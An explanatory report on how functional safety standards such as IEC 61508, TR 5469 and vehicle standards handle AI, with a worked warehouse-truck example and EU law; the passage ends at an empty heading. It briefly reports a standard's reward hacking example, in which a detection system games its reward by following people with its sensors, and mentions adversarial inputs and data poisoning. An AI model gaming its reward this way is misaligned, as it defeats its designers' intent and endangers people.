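# Safety concerns that AI raises outside functional safety, and why functional safety standards leave them out

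## What functional safety covers: terms and a worked example

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a light barrier that stops a press when a hand comes near, a valve that opens before a vessel bursts, or the emergency stop on a conveyor. Engineers decide what such a system must do and how dependable it must be, then gather evidence that it is that dependable. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Process plants, machinery and nuclear power have their own versions of it.

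Manufacturers have started to build AI into machines that need this kind of protection, and sometimes into the protective system itself. AI raises concerns that the founders of functional safety did not have in mind. Someone may attack the system. It may protect some people less well than others. Workers may lose skills or suffer strain from working beside it, and its sensors may record people without their consent. Its failure may also disrupt public services. Whether functional safety should cover these concerns depends a good deal on the exact meanings of its terms.

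### The vocabulary, applied to a warehouse truck

The key definitions of IEC 61508 reappear in TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An invented but ordinary example makes them easier to follow. A driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse. One aisle is closed to people, but about once every two years somebody walks in anyway, to take a short cut or pick up something they dropped. A camera on the truck feeds a neural network trained to detect people. When the network reports a person in the aisle, the truck brakes to a standstill.

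| Term | Meaning in IEC 61508 | On the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A crushed leg, a toppled rack |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A heavy vehicle in motion |
| Hazardous event | An event that may result in harm | The truck drives towards a person in the aisle |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often the truck would hit someone, and how badly |
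| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that people accept in a given context | The collision rate that law, regulator and operator will accept |
| Equipment under control | The machine, vehicle or plant that carries the hazard | The truck (its navigation computer counts separately, as the control system) |
| Safety function | An action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event | Stopping before the truck reaches the person |
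| Functional safety | The part of overall safety that depends on protective systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly | Whether camera, network and brakes do their job when someone walks in |

Safety as a whole is then freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The official documents differ on what makes a risk tolerable. In TR 5469 the criterion is the current state of the art, while in the older guidance on risk, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), it is the current values of society. The state of the art changes when technology improves, and values change when people change their minds about what they will put up with. The 2010 guidance also lists the views of those exposed to the hazard among the important factors, along with legal requirements and regulators' guidelines. So the people in the warehouse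 have a say in principle, though only about harm as the table defines it.

Functional safety also excludes some protective measures. IEC's example, which Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* reprints, is an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat is not, because it does not have to respond to anything, even though it may protect against the same hazard. The "other risk reduction measures" in the definition include non-technical ones, and a person can be part of a protective system, for instance an operator who reads a display and shuts a valve.

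### The three steps of risk reduction

Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first try to remove or limit the hazard through design, then add guards and protective devices against the remaining risk, and finally tell users about any risk still left. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give an example of each from machinery: a weaker engine that limits the speed of moving parts, a light barrier that triggers a shutdown, and a warning sign. Engineers should not rely on a sign, the least effective of the three, where a light barrier would work.

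Limiting the truck to walking pace would be inherently safe design. The camera and brakes are a protective device, and the notice at the end of the aisle is information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, protective devices, and ISO/IEC offer no method for AI in the other two. TR 5469 therefore doesn't cover an AI program that plans the aisles so that people and trucks never meet, or one that briefs new staff on the dangers, even if someone's life depends on it.

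AI tends to end up in the protective device because it can help keep a machine safe without slowing it down all the time. Adler and Klaes point out that permanently limiting a robot's speed and force makes it safer but less useful. A function that slows the robot only when a person is close recovers most of the lost performance, but it has to interpret the robot's surroundings, and developers use machine learning for that. The warehouse operator has a similar choice between a truck that always drives slowly and a fast one with a camera.

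### Random and systematic failures

A protective device can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from wear and degradation, such as a solder joint that cracks after years of vibration. Nobody can predict when a given camera will break, but across thousands of cameras the rate is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, uses definitions from an ISO report under which a systematic failure happens with a probability of 1 whenever its conditions occur.

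In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random failures. Software drew attention to systematic failures, because software does not wear out. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) lists several sources of systematic failure, including wrong specifications, forgotten safety functions, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and poor maintenance. It also cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents, which traced 44% of the control system failures to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but specification led by a wide margin.

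The standard treats hardware and systematic failures differently because the IEC considers that hardware failures can be estimated with reasonable accuracy, but that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. The usual remedy, a second identical channel, is very effective when one channel may break but of little use when both contain the same software error. For systematic failures, engineers therefore follow tables of recommended techniques, which become more demanding as the required dependability rises. If they meet all the requirements, they may claim the target figure for the whole function, although that claim is based on industrial experience and judgement rather than measurement.

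Functional safety works best when somebody can write down what the system should do. In an example from IEC, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. An engineer can trace that requirement into the design, test it at 2.5 and 2.7 bar, and then say whether the system complies. The truck must stop when there is a person in the aisle, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. The developers supply labelled images instead, so the training data take the place of the specification.

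ISO/IEC describe several consequences. Without individual requirements, developers have nothing to trace a piece of behaviour back to. Safety measures can also affect one another. If the developers add images of crouching people to fix one weakness, the retraining may alter how well the network detects people behind pallets, so they cannot test fixes for the two weaknesses in isolation. Ordinary software tests rely on some correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program, which a trained network mostly lacks. The warehouse may also change after training, with new lighting or a new uniform, so that new images differ from the ones the developers used.

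Existing methods are still useful for AI. The code that runs a neural network is ordinary software, and engineers can often check it as such. The parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, are harder to check because they may be too complex for anyone to understand or verify. TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I fits existing standards. Class II fits them in part and needs additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

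The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt this scheme if the final text follows the drafts. The draft scope of part 1, on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Adler and Klaes see a problem with the committees simply writing new tables of techniques for machine learning. The new techniques ought to be as effective for AI as the old ones are for programmed software, but the standards contain no measure of how effective the old ones are. The standards count all software faults as systematic, and their numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. In 2022, Adler and Klaes also put the error rate of common image and data classifiers at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, but models have changed a great deal since then. The lack of a measure is the more lasting objection, because a better network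 does not provide one.

Now suppose that the truck's training data include nobody crouching in a dark raincoat. The network may miss such a person every time. The truck takes many pictures on its way down the aisle, which helps if the errors are independent, but here they all have the same cause. A second camera with the same network fails along with the first. Diversity gives some protection, and Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, suggest separate teams, different training data and different types of sensor.

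Strictly speaking, nothing in the truck has broken at that moment. In *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the Chinese words for safety and security, Zhao (2026) also points out that a vehicle's perception system can create a safety risk through its limited performance, even without any random hardware fault. A neighbouring discipline, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases and has its own standard, ISO 21448.

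### From hazard analysis to a safety integrity level

A hazard analysis determines what a safety function has to do. In this example, the function has to stop the truck before it reaches a person in the closed aisle. A risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The level applies to the whole function, from camera to brakes, so a camera on its own does not have a SIL in this sense.

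Engineers must first determine how often the function has to act. If that is no more than once a year, the function operates in low demand mode. The truck's function meets this condition, even though its camera runs all day. Intertek (2026), a certification company, compares this with a home smoke alarm, which senses continuously but may never have to sound. In an aisle where people come and go every hour, the truck's function would operate in high demand mode, and engineers would use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

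For low demand mode, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of this probability. The target ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024).

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
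| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The rest is a division. The required probability follows from the hazard rate that is still tolerable and the demand rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains. Someone enters the aisle once in two years, so the demand rate is 0.5 per year. Assume, pessimistically, that every entry without a stop ends in a serious collision, and that the tolerable rate for such collisions is one in 1,000 years, or 0.001 per year. Then

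required probability of failure on demand = 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

which is a risk reduction factor of 500 and falls in SIL 2. The figures are invented, and in practice the argument would be about the 0.001. IEC notes that targets usually differ between employees and the public, and that a single safety function can use up only part of the total risk a worker may bear.

Other measures also count toward the required risk reduction. If a switch on the aisle gate cut the truck's power in nine entries out of ten, and shared no parts with the camera system, the camera would need a factor of only 50, and SIL 1 would be enough. The reduction in this calculation lowers only the frequency of accidents, not their severity. In an example from IEC, a risk reduction of 80 means that a fatal accident that would happen once in ten years happens once in about 800 years.

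The next task is to show that the hardware meets the target. For a single channel, the main term in the formula is

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and T is the time between tests. A fault that arises at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, hence the division by two. Suppose the truck's camera is as reliable as the pressure transmitter in the example from The 61508 Association, with five such failures in ten million hours. A yearly test then gives about 0.0022, which misses the target of 0.002 before anyone has counted the computer or the brakes. Testing every six months brings it down to 0.0011 and leaves some room for both.

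Results like this are sensitive to their assumptions. The Association's full example, a pressure protection system with duplicated valves, starts with a risk reduction factor of 777. This drops to 295 after allowances for shared causes of failure and for tests that do not find every fault, though both values are in SIL 2. More importantly, λ is a rate of breakdown, so a camera that works perfectly adds nothing to the sum, even if the network it feeds cannot detect dark raincoats.

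### What the SIL does not settle

Suppose, generously, that the engineers also deal with the raincoats, and that the truck actually fails in no more than 2 of every 1,000 entries. A worker in that warehouse might still want to know a good deal more.

The calculation treats breakdowns as random, so it doesn't account for deliberate attacks. An attacker who has found a pattern that hides a person from the network can choose when to use it, and the average over past entries is a poor guide to the risk on that day. Zhao lists remote compromise, poisoned training data and bypassed authorisation as ways to attack the same kind of perception system. IEC 61508 largely leaves precautions against attackers to other standards.

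The 0.002 is an average over all the people who enter, so it doesn't show whether the truck detects everyone equally well. If few of them use wheelchairs, the figure for wheelchair users could be much higher and the truck would still be SIL 2.

The camera has to run on every shift to catch an event that happens once in two years, so it also records everybody else the truck passes on its way to the closed aisle. If the company keeps the pictures, it has a record of who was where and when they took a break. Keeping that record is not harm as IEC 61508 defines it.

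The truck may also affect the people who work beside it. They may stop looking out for trucks because this one has always stopped, or find it wearing to keep pace with a machine that never tires. IEC 61508 counts damage to health as harm, so strain that makes someone ill might technically qualify. But engineers derive safety functions from specific hazardous events, and it is hard to identify one when the illness comes from three years of ordinary shifts.

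## What functional safety standards say they leave out

Standards committees know about several of these gaps and state them in the scope clause, the short section at the front of a standard that defines what the standard covers and excludes.

A scope clause is good evidence of where a standard's requirements end. Every interested national committee can take part in IEC's technical committees, so many parties will have argued over the wording. The clause is weaker evidence of why a limit exists, since committees seldom explain their reasons there, and it shows little about what manufacturers do. A manufacturer may guard carefully against attackers under another standard, or neglect something that the scope plainly includes.

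### The third edition of IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508 is still current, and IEC lists the next edition as in development. The final vote on part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected date. The fullest public version of the scope is a draft that IEC circulated for an earlier vote in February 2025, with a warning that the text could change. The shorter scope text for the final version has the same main limits on human factors and security.

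The draft excludes hazards that arise from the protective equipment itself, such as electric shock. IEC 61508 therefore has no requirement that deals with a technician getting a shock from the live housing of the truck's camera. Other standards cover that hazard. IEC 62061, the IEC's functional safety standard for machinery, makes the same exclusion and refers readers to IEC 60204-1 for protection against shock. Such an exclusion is harmless as long as the companion standard exists and people use it. The camera also records everyone who passes. That concern comes from the equipment itself too, but the scope of IEC 61508 names no companion standard for it.

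The draft requires engineers to consider human influence in their safety strategy, but it does not go into detail about designing for people. According to the foreword, the requirements on human factors, meaning the way people interact with equipment, apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and the draft refers to outside guidance for the rest. If an operator has to read a display and shut a valve, for example, the analysis must allow for her mistakes, but the standard has little on how to lay out the display.

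The IEC draft of part 4, which contains the definitions, describes human error as a discrepancy between the action somebody took or omitted and the one intended or required. By that definition, an operator's fading skill involves no error until it leads to a wrong action or omission, and the loss of skill is not harm either.

The IEC draft of part 1 treats deliberate attack similarly. It requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for every relevant phase of the system's life. It does not cover the precautions that keep unauthorised people from interfering, or the security policies and services a system may need. IEC points to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security and the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security for those. In the warehouse, the analysts would have to ask whether someone could tamper with the camera or its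 training data, and then look elsewhere for ways to prevent it.

The same draft contains a stronger statement that if an assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk, it is "essential" to take measures in all relevant phases so that functional safety is still achieved. Standards normally express requirements with the word "shall", so it is unclear how binding "essential" would be. The scope text for the final version doesn't contain the statement, although the full standard still might. Either way, IEC 61508 requires engineers to look for possible attacks but doesn't explain how to stop them.

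IEC 61508 also excludes a single system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so, which in low demand mode means a risk reduction factor of ten or less. An AI function that cuts a risk by a factor of eight could therefore fall outside the standard, even if a company installed it in thousands of warehouses. The standard is mainly about protecting people and the environment, but because failures can also be expensive, IEC allows engineers to use it to protect equipment or products.

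For AI, the draft covers Class I software, and Class II together with TS 22440, but has no such entry for Class III. A note still allows engineers to apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. They could assess the processor in the truck against a target for random breakdowns even though the standard has no requirements for the network running on it. A buyer who saw a SIL on the processor's data sheet could easily mistake it for an assurance about the network. The IEC draft of part 3, on software, lists Classes II and III without a verb, so a reader cannot tell whether they are covered or excluded.

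### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 assigns a class to each component, so one product can contain several classes. The class describes how well engineers can deal with the component and has little to do with how dangerous it is. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be Class I, and so can a learned model if people can extract and validate the knowledge in its parameters. An unchanged network could move from Class III to Class II if somebody published a better method.

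The other axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. ISO/IEC offer the following levels as an example scheme. The truck examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses wear in the brakes |
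| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes some of the braking code |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | A program that writes code for a maintenance display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A scheduler that changes how often trucks and people meet |
| D | Outside the safety function and without any effect on it, thanks to separation | A stock-counting program in a sandbox |

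Engineers then combine the two axes. At levels A1 to C, the class determines whether existing standards are enough, and the additional requirements for Class II depend on the level. At level D, the class makes no difference because existing concepts are enough to keep the AI separate from the safety function. Systems at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, but a level D system may keep learning in use.

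The simplest way to get an opaque model onto the truck is therefore to separate it from the brakes, which is sensible engineering for preventing collisions. But the company could also install a second program that uses the same camera to record how fast each worker walks. If that program is well separated from the brakes, it belongs to level D, and the scheme requires no further scrutiny of it.

### Attack, automation and explainability in TR 5469

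TR 5469 gives two definitions of risk. The general standard on risk management defines it as "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to include an objective such as fair treatment. The functional safety definition is the probability and severity of harm. TR 5469 describes both as valid for AI, but states that every later reference to risk in the document has the functional safety meaning.

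The chapter on the properties of AI systems follows that decision. It distinguishes attacks that break the software, for instance by overflowing a memory buffer, from inputs that leave the software intact but lead the model to a wrong answer. ISO/IEC leave the first kind to ordinary security standards. They review attacks and defences for the second kind, but a note limits the aim to keeping the system functionally safe under an AI-specific threat. Controlling the malevolent action itself is out of scope. Another note warns that the properties that make a system resilient to attack conflict with those that make it functionally safe, and leaves that conflict to a higher-level decision about whether the system is suitable.

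ISO/IEC also say that engineers may in some cases omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This is reasonable for somebody who tricks his own machine for fun. But it might also apply to warehouse workers who fool the camera because every stop costs them part of a bonus, and their reason would matter a good deal.

ISO/IEC warn that human supervision of an automated system sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In their example, an automated car is going slowly because there is black ice on the road, and the driver, who doesn't know about the ice, takes over because he doesn't understand why the car is so slow. The harm in this example is a crash, and the chapter doesn't discuss whether years of supervising such a car make someone a worse driver. It does warn that people become less aware of the risks of a mature technology over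 time, and it mentions awareness training as one remedy.

TR 5469 treats explainability, the ability to show which factors led to a result, as important because it helps developers find errors and investigators reconstruct accidents. In the same discussion, it gives fairness and privacy one sentence each, saying that a lack of transparency can pose risks to fairness and that a high degree of transparency can conflict with privacy. It does not go on to give a method for protecting either.

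The committee's priorities are clearest in its example of reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. In the example, a system rewarded for detecting people follows them around with its sensors. ISO/IEC present this as a danger because the system may miss critical events elsewhere, but they do not treat following people around as part of the problem.

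Unequal protection gets more attention, at least indirectly. ISO/IEC name bias and gaps in the training data as sources of risk, and they warn that a model that keeps learning from common cases may get worse at handling rare ones. Developers who take this seriously will collect more images of wheelchair users, but ISO/IEC don't require them to compare the failure rate for wheelchair users with the rate for everyone else.

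Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that TR 5469 does not fit an important type of machine, even on its own terms. He reads the report as describing an AI system in two parts: a model that holds knowledge, like an oracle, and an ordinary program that consults it to make a prediction. Many systems work like this, but in adaptive control the neural network is part of the controller and helps to issue the commands. His examples include a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Its control system interpreted what the pilot wanted and found a combination of control surfaces and engine thrust to achieve it, even when some of the surfaces were no longer available. Wrong commands from such a controller directly change how the aircraft behaves and may cause harm.

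Ladkin also complains that the report does not define its two central terms, "model" and "algorithm". His quotations differ from the published wording, probably because they come from a draft. The final text meets part of his criticism by defining an AI model and describing it as computing results, which could include a controller's commands, from parameters and inputs. His conclusion that the report does not deal adequately with adaptive control still stands, but for a different reason. Some adaptive controllers keep learning in operation, which the scheme rules out at every level where the AI could affect safety.

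### The planned requirements in TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. Ladkin notes that courts may still take such a document as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements, and the new edition of IEC 61508 depends on it for Class II software. In the original proposal, ISO/IEC explained that the specification was needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to BSI, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing the specification.

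The scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system with AI in it, and AI as a tool for designing, developing and verifying safety functions. ISO/IEC intend people to use part 1 with the functional safety standards that apply to their product, so the definitions of harm in those standards presumably carry over. The original proposal also included general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The proposal for part 3 still includes them, but the German standards body's current summaries of parts 1 and 2 do not. The summaries may omit them only for brevity, but even the original proposal covered only security threats that affect safety.

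ISO/IEC deleted the original single document from their programme on 6 May 2024 and replaced it with a three-part series covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC's comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is several stages from publication. If part 1 is no further along, IEC 61508 will allow Class II software on condition that developers meet requirements that have not yet been published.

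### Harm and its causes in four vehicle standards

Road vehicles have their own standards, whose scope depends heavily on what they count as harm and which causes they include. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions in three of these standards before proposing wider definitions. The fourth, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, ISO, 2024), deals with AI.

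| Standard | What counts as harm or loss | Which causes count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 (2018), functional safety | Physical injury or damage to persons | Malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent |
| ISO 21448 (2022), SOTIF | As in ISO 26262 | An inadequate specification or inadequate performance, including failure to deal with foreseeable indirect misuse |
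| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in vehicles | Presumably as in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it adapts and extends | Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies of the AI system |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | A substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment to the injury or death of animals or people | The definition names no particular cause |

ISO 26262 is narrower than IEC 61508 because it does not count property damage as harm. If the warehouse truck were a road vehicle, a toppled rack would count only if it injured somebody. Koopman and Widen also find that the standard assumes, without saying so, that a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. The network that misses a crouching person in a dark raincoat challenges that assumption, because it is unsafe even though nothing in it has broken.

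ISO 21448 exists for such cases. It covers two types of insufficiency: incomplete requirements and technical limits. Either may cause no trouble until the vehicle meets a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition. In the truck's case, that is the crouching person in the raincoat. The developers may never have specified that the truck must detect people in this posture, or they may have specified it but built a network that cannot do it. Engineers look for triggering conditions, by experiment among other means, and try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. ISO 21448 allows for the fact that some unknown scenarios will always remain, but it presumes that engineers can make the specification complete enough before they deploy the vehicle.

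SOTIF therefore covers more causes of harm than functional safety does, but the same kinds of harm. It also covers some human behaviour, since a performance insufficiency can be an inability to prevent or detect foreseeable indirect misuse. An example could be a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually drives safely. This brings automation bias into a safety standard, but only as a possible cause of a crash.

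ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to AI. It covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, because ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis, leaving it to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and similar standards. If this earlier work misses a concern, the AI developers will not receive a requirement to address it.

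Suppose a robotaxi is unsure of the situation and stops, as its designers intended, in front of an ambulance, and the patient dies because of the delay. Under ISO 26262, there may be no malfunction. Under ISO 21448, the specification was arguably inadequate because it did not allow for ambulances, although Koopman and Widen observe that the standard emphasizes crashes. Under UL 4600, the death is a loss whatever caused it. But UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe, define "safe", so a broad definition of loss does not guarantee a broad analysis. The losses it lists are also all physical, so a delay to an ambulance that did not affect the patient would be hard to include, however often such delays happened.

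### Four kinds of exclusion

The limits in these documents differ in kind, and the difference affects what anyone could do about them.

Some exclusions concern the type of harm. Covert recording, unfair treatment that injures nobody and the interruption of a public service do not meet any of the definitions above. Psychological strain is a borderline case under IEC 61508, because distress that stops short of illness probably would not count as damage to health. IEC 61508 and UL 4600 count damage to property as harm, but ISO 26262 does not. The standards therefore differ on which physical harms they include, but none includes loss of privacy.

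Other exclusions concern the cause of harm. IEC 61508 leaves out electric shock from the protective equipment and most of the work of protecting against attackers, and ISO 26262 leaves out limited performance, though the harm in each case is an ordinary injury. Circumstances can also put a harm out of scope, because a safety claim often holds only under the conditions for which designers built the system. Koopman and Widen point out that engineers have often relied on human operators to stay within those conditions, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without an operator, the system itself has to recognise the limits of those conditions and respond safely if it is suddenly outside them.

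No scope clause excludes harm based on who bears it, so this exclusion has to be inferred from the standards' methods. In ISO 26262, severity is the extent of harm to "one or more individuals", and Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement to examine how the risks from separate hazards relate or to add them up. Engineers could accept ten hazards one by one, each with a small enough risk, without noticing that all ten affect wheelchair users most. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. The total can show that the overall risk is too high, but not which groups bear most of it, because the risks are summed per vehicle and not per group.

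The remaining limits concern the means of reducing risk. Protective functions that need less than SIL 1, detailed display design and password management can all prevent injuries, but IEC 61508 has few or no requirements for them. TR 5469's restriction to protective devices is another such limit, as is the exclusion of Class III software from safety functions. The committees exclude this software for lack of methods, even though its failures could cause harm.

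A companion standard can close a gap in causes or means without changing anything else. ISO 21448 did this for limited performance, keeping the same definition of harm and the same idea of unreasonable risk. To cover a new type of harm, a committee would need to define it, find a way to grade its severity and decide how much is tolerable. Laws on data protection and discrimination already define harm more broadly, but they don't set a tolerable rate of failure. Unequal protection falls between these cases, because the injuries are physical and engineers can count them. They would only have to count them separately for different groups and decide how large a difference to accept.

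### Stated and inferred reasons

When committees give any reason for leaving a subject out, it is usually that another standard covers it. IEC refers to other documents for security and, in machinery, for electric shock. Similarly, IEC 61508 is a generic standard meant mainly to help sector committees write their own, and IEC leaves the choice of SIL for a particular risk to people with detailed knowledge of the sector. For AI, the stated reason is that the field is immature. ISO says AI has such a wide range of applications, and the state of the art changes so fast, that detailed requirements are not possible, so ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A limit of this kind should shrink as methods improve.

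These reasons do not explain the definition of harm. IEC's scope clause gives no reason for leaving out privacy or fairness, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible one is that the method needs events that engineers can count and grade. The truck calculation started from a tolerable rate of collisions, but there is no accepted tolerable rate of surveillance. History probably contributed too, since the people who designed protection for presses and boilers were trying to prevent crushed hands and explosions. Neither explanation implies that a committee considered the wider concerns and rejected them.

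In human factors, the reference to other documents is weaker than it looks, because it leads engineers to research but not to a companion standard that turns the research into requirements. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reports that IEC had planned a separate standard on human factors and functional safety, but the project fell through. The new passage in part 1 refers mainly to the existing literature. Ladkin, who helped to write the passage, was fairly pleased with it, and hoped to revive the project for a separate standard once key people had time.

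Ladkin was much less happy about security, which he described as "essentially completely left out" of the 2022 committee draft. He had reduced his work on IEC 61508 from December 2019 because of how the issue was handled. He also called IEC 63069, the guidance on combining safety and security, "awful", and the new edition refers readers to it. He attributes this to engineers without a background in computer science having only a superficial knowledge of security, and to large companies manoeuvring to avoid responsibility and liability.

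This account comes from an insider who had lost an argument, and it lacks the committee's side. The 2025 draft requires engineers to consider attacks in the hazard and risk analysis, so "completely left out" would be too strong a description of that draft. Ladkin's one piece of first-hand evidence about the motive is that he heard a senior safety engineer at a very large company say that nothing effective could be done about Triton, malware that attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in 2017. Ladkin disagreed. He estimated that about 90% of the vulnerabilities in a public list for industrial systems came from programs that did not check the type of their inputs strictly enough. That is a rough figure from an email, but such faults are also ordinary software errors, which IEC 61508 already has requirements for avoiding.

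## What the law protects beyond physical safety

A company that sells the warehouse truck in the European Union must comply with EU law as well as any standards it chooses to follow. EU law recognises several kinds of harm that functional safety standards leave out. The rules that matter most for the truck take effect at different times, and the European Commission has yet to write some of them.

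| Law | Starts to apply | What it governs on the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation | 2018 | Pictures of identifiable people |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for people the truck injures |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The whole machine, including camera, network and brakes |
| AI Act, rules for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | A program that monitors workers |
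| AI requirements for machinery, still to be written | By 2 August 2028 | The network that triggers the brakes |

### How a standard counts as proof

EU product laws state their requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards, which are voluntary. Standards that the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal are called harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

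The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, limits it to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, contains the same limit. Meeting a functional safety standard that defines harm as injury and damage therefore does not fulfil a duty about privacy or equal treatment. Even with a faultless SIL 2 calculation, the truck's maker would need other evidence for those duties.

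IEC 61508 does not give a presumption of conformity even for the brakes. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) explained that the European version of IEC 61508 was not harmonised under any product directive, although manufacturers could use it to support their declarations. Sovrano and Masetti expected the EU to harmonise or replace it by 2024. Machinery makers usually rely on sector standards such as IEC 62061 instead.

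The European Commission has been reviewing around 670 machinery standards to relist them under the new Regulation. According to draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), it will attach restrictions where an old standard does not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety. A manufacturer may therefore find a familiar standard listed with a note that excludes AI from the presumption of conformity.

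### Health, safety and fundamental rights

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its duties start later. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces these terms through the Act. Health includes psychological health, and safety includes safety at work and the safety of property. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as human dignity, the protection of personal data and freedom from discrimination. The Act also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

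The AI Act defines risk almost exactly as IEC 61508 does, but more can count as harm under the Act. If a company records when each worker takes a break, a protected interest is at stake even if nobody is hurt. People disagree about whether an infringement of a right can be measured as a risk.

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as monitoring and evaluating the performance and behaviour of workers.

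The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency does not qualify. The braking network qualifies because of its purpose. A route planner could also qualify, even if it was not intended for safety, because a malfunction might send the truck into a busy aisle.

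The program that uses the truck's camera to record how fast each worker walks would not be a safety component, but it would probably still be high-risk because it monitors workers. Separating it from the brakes is enough for TR 5469 but does not change that classification.

### Duties on data, oversight and security

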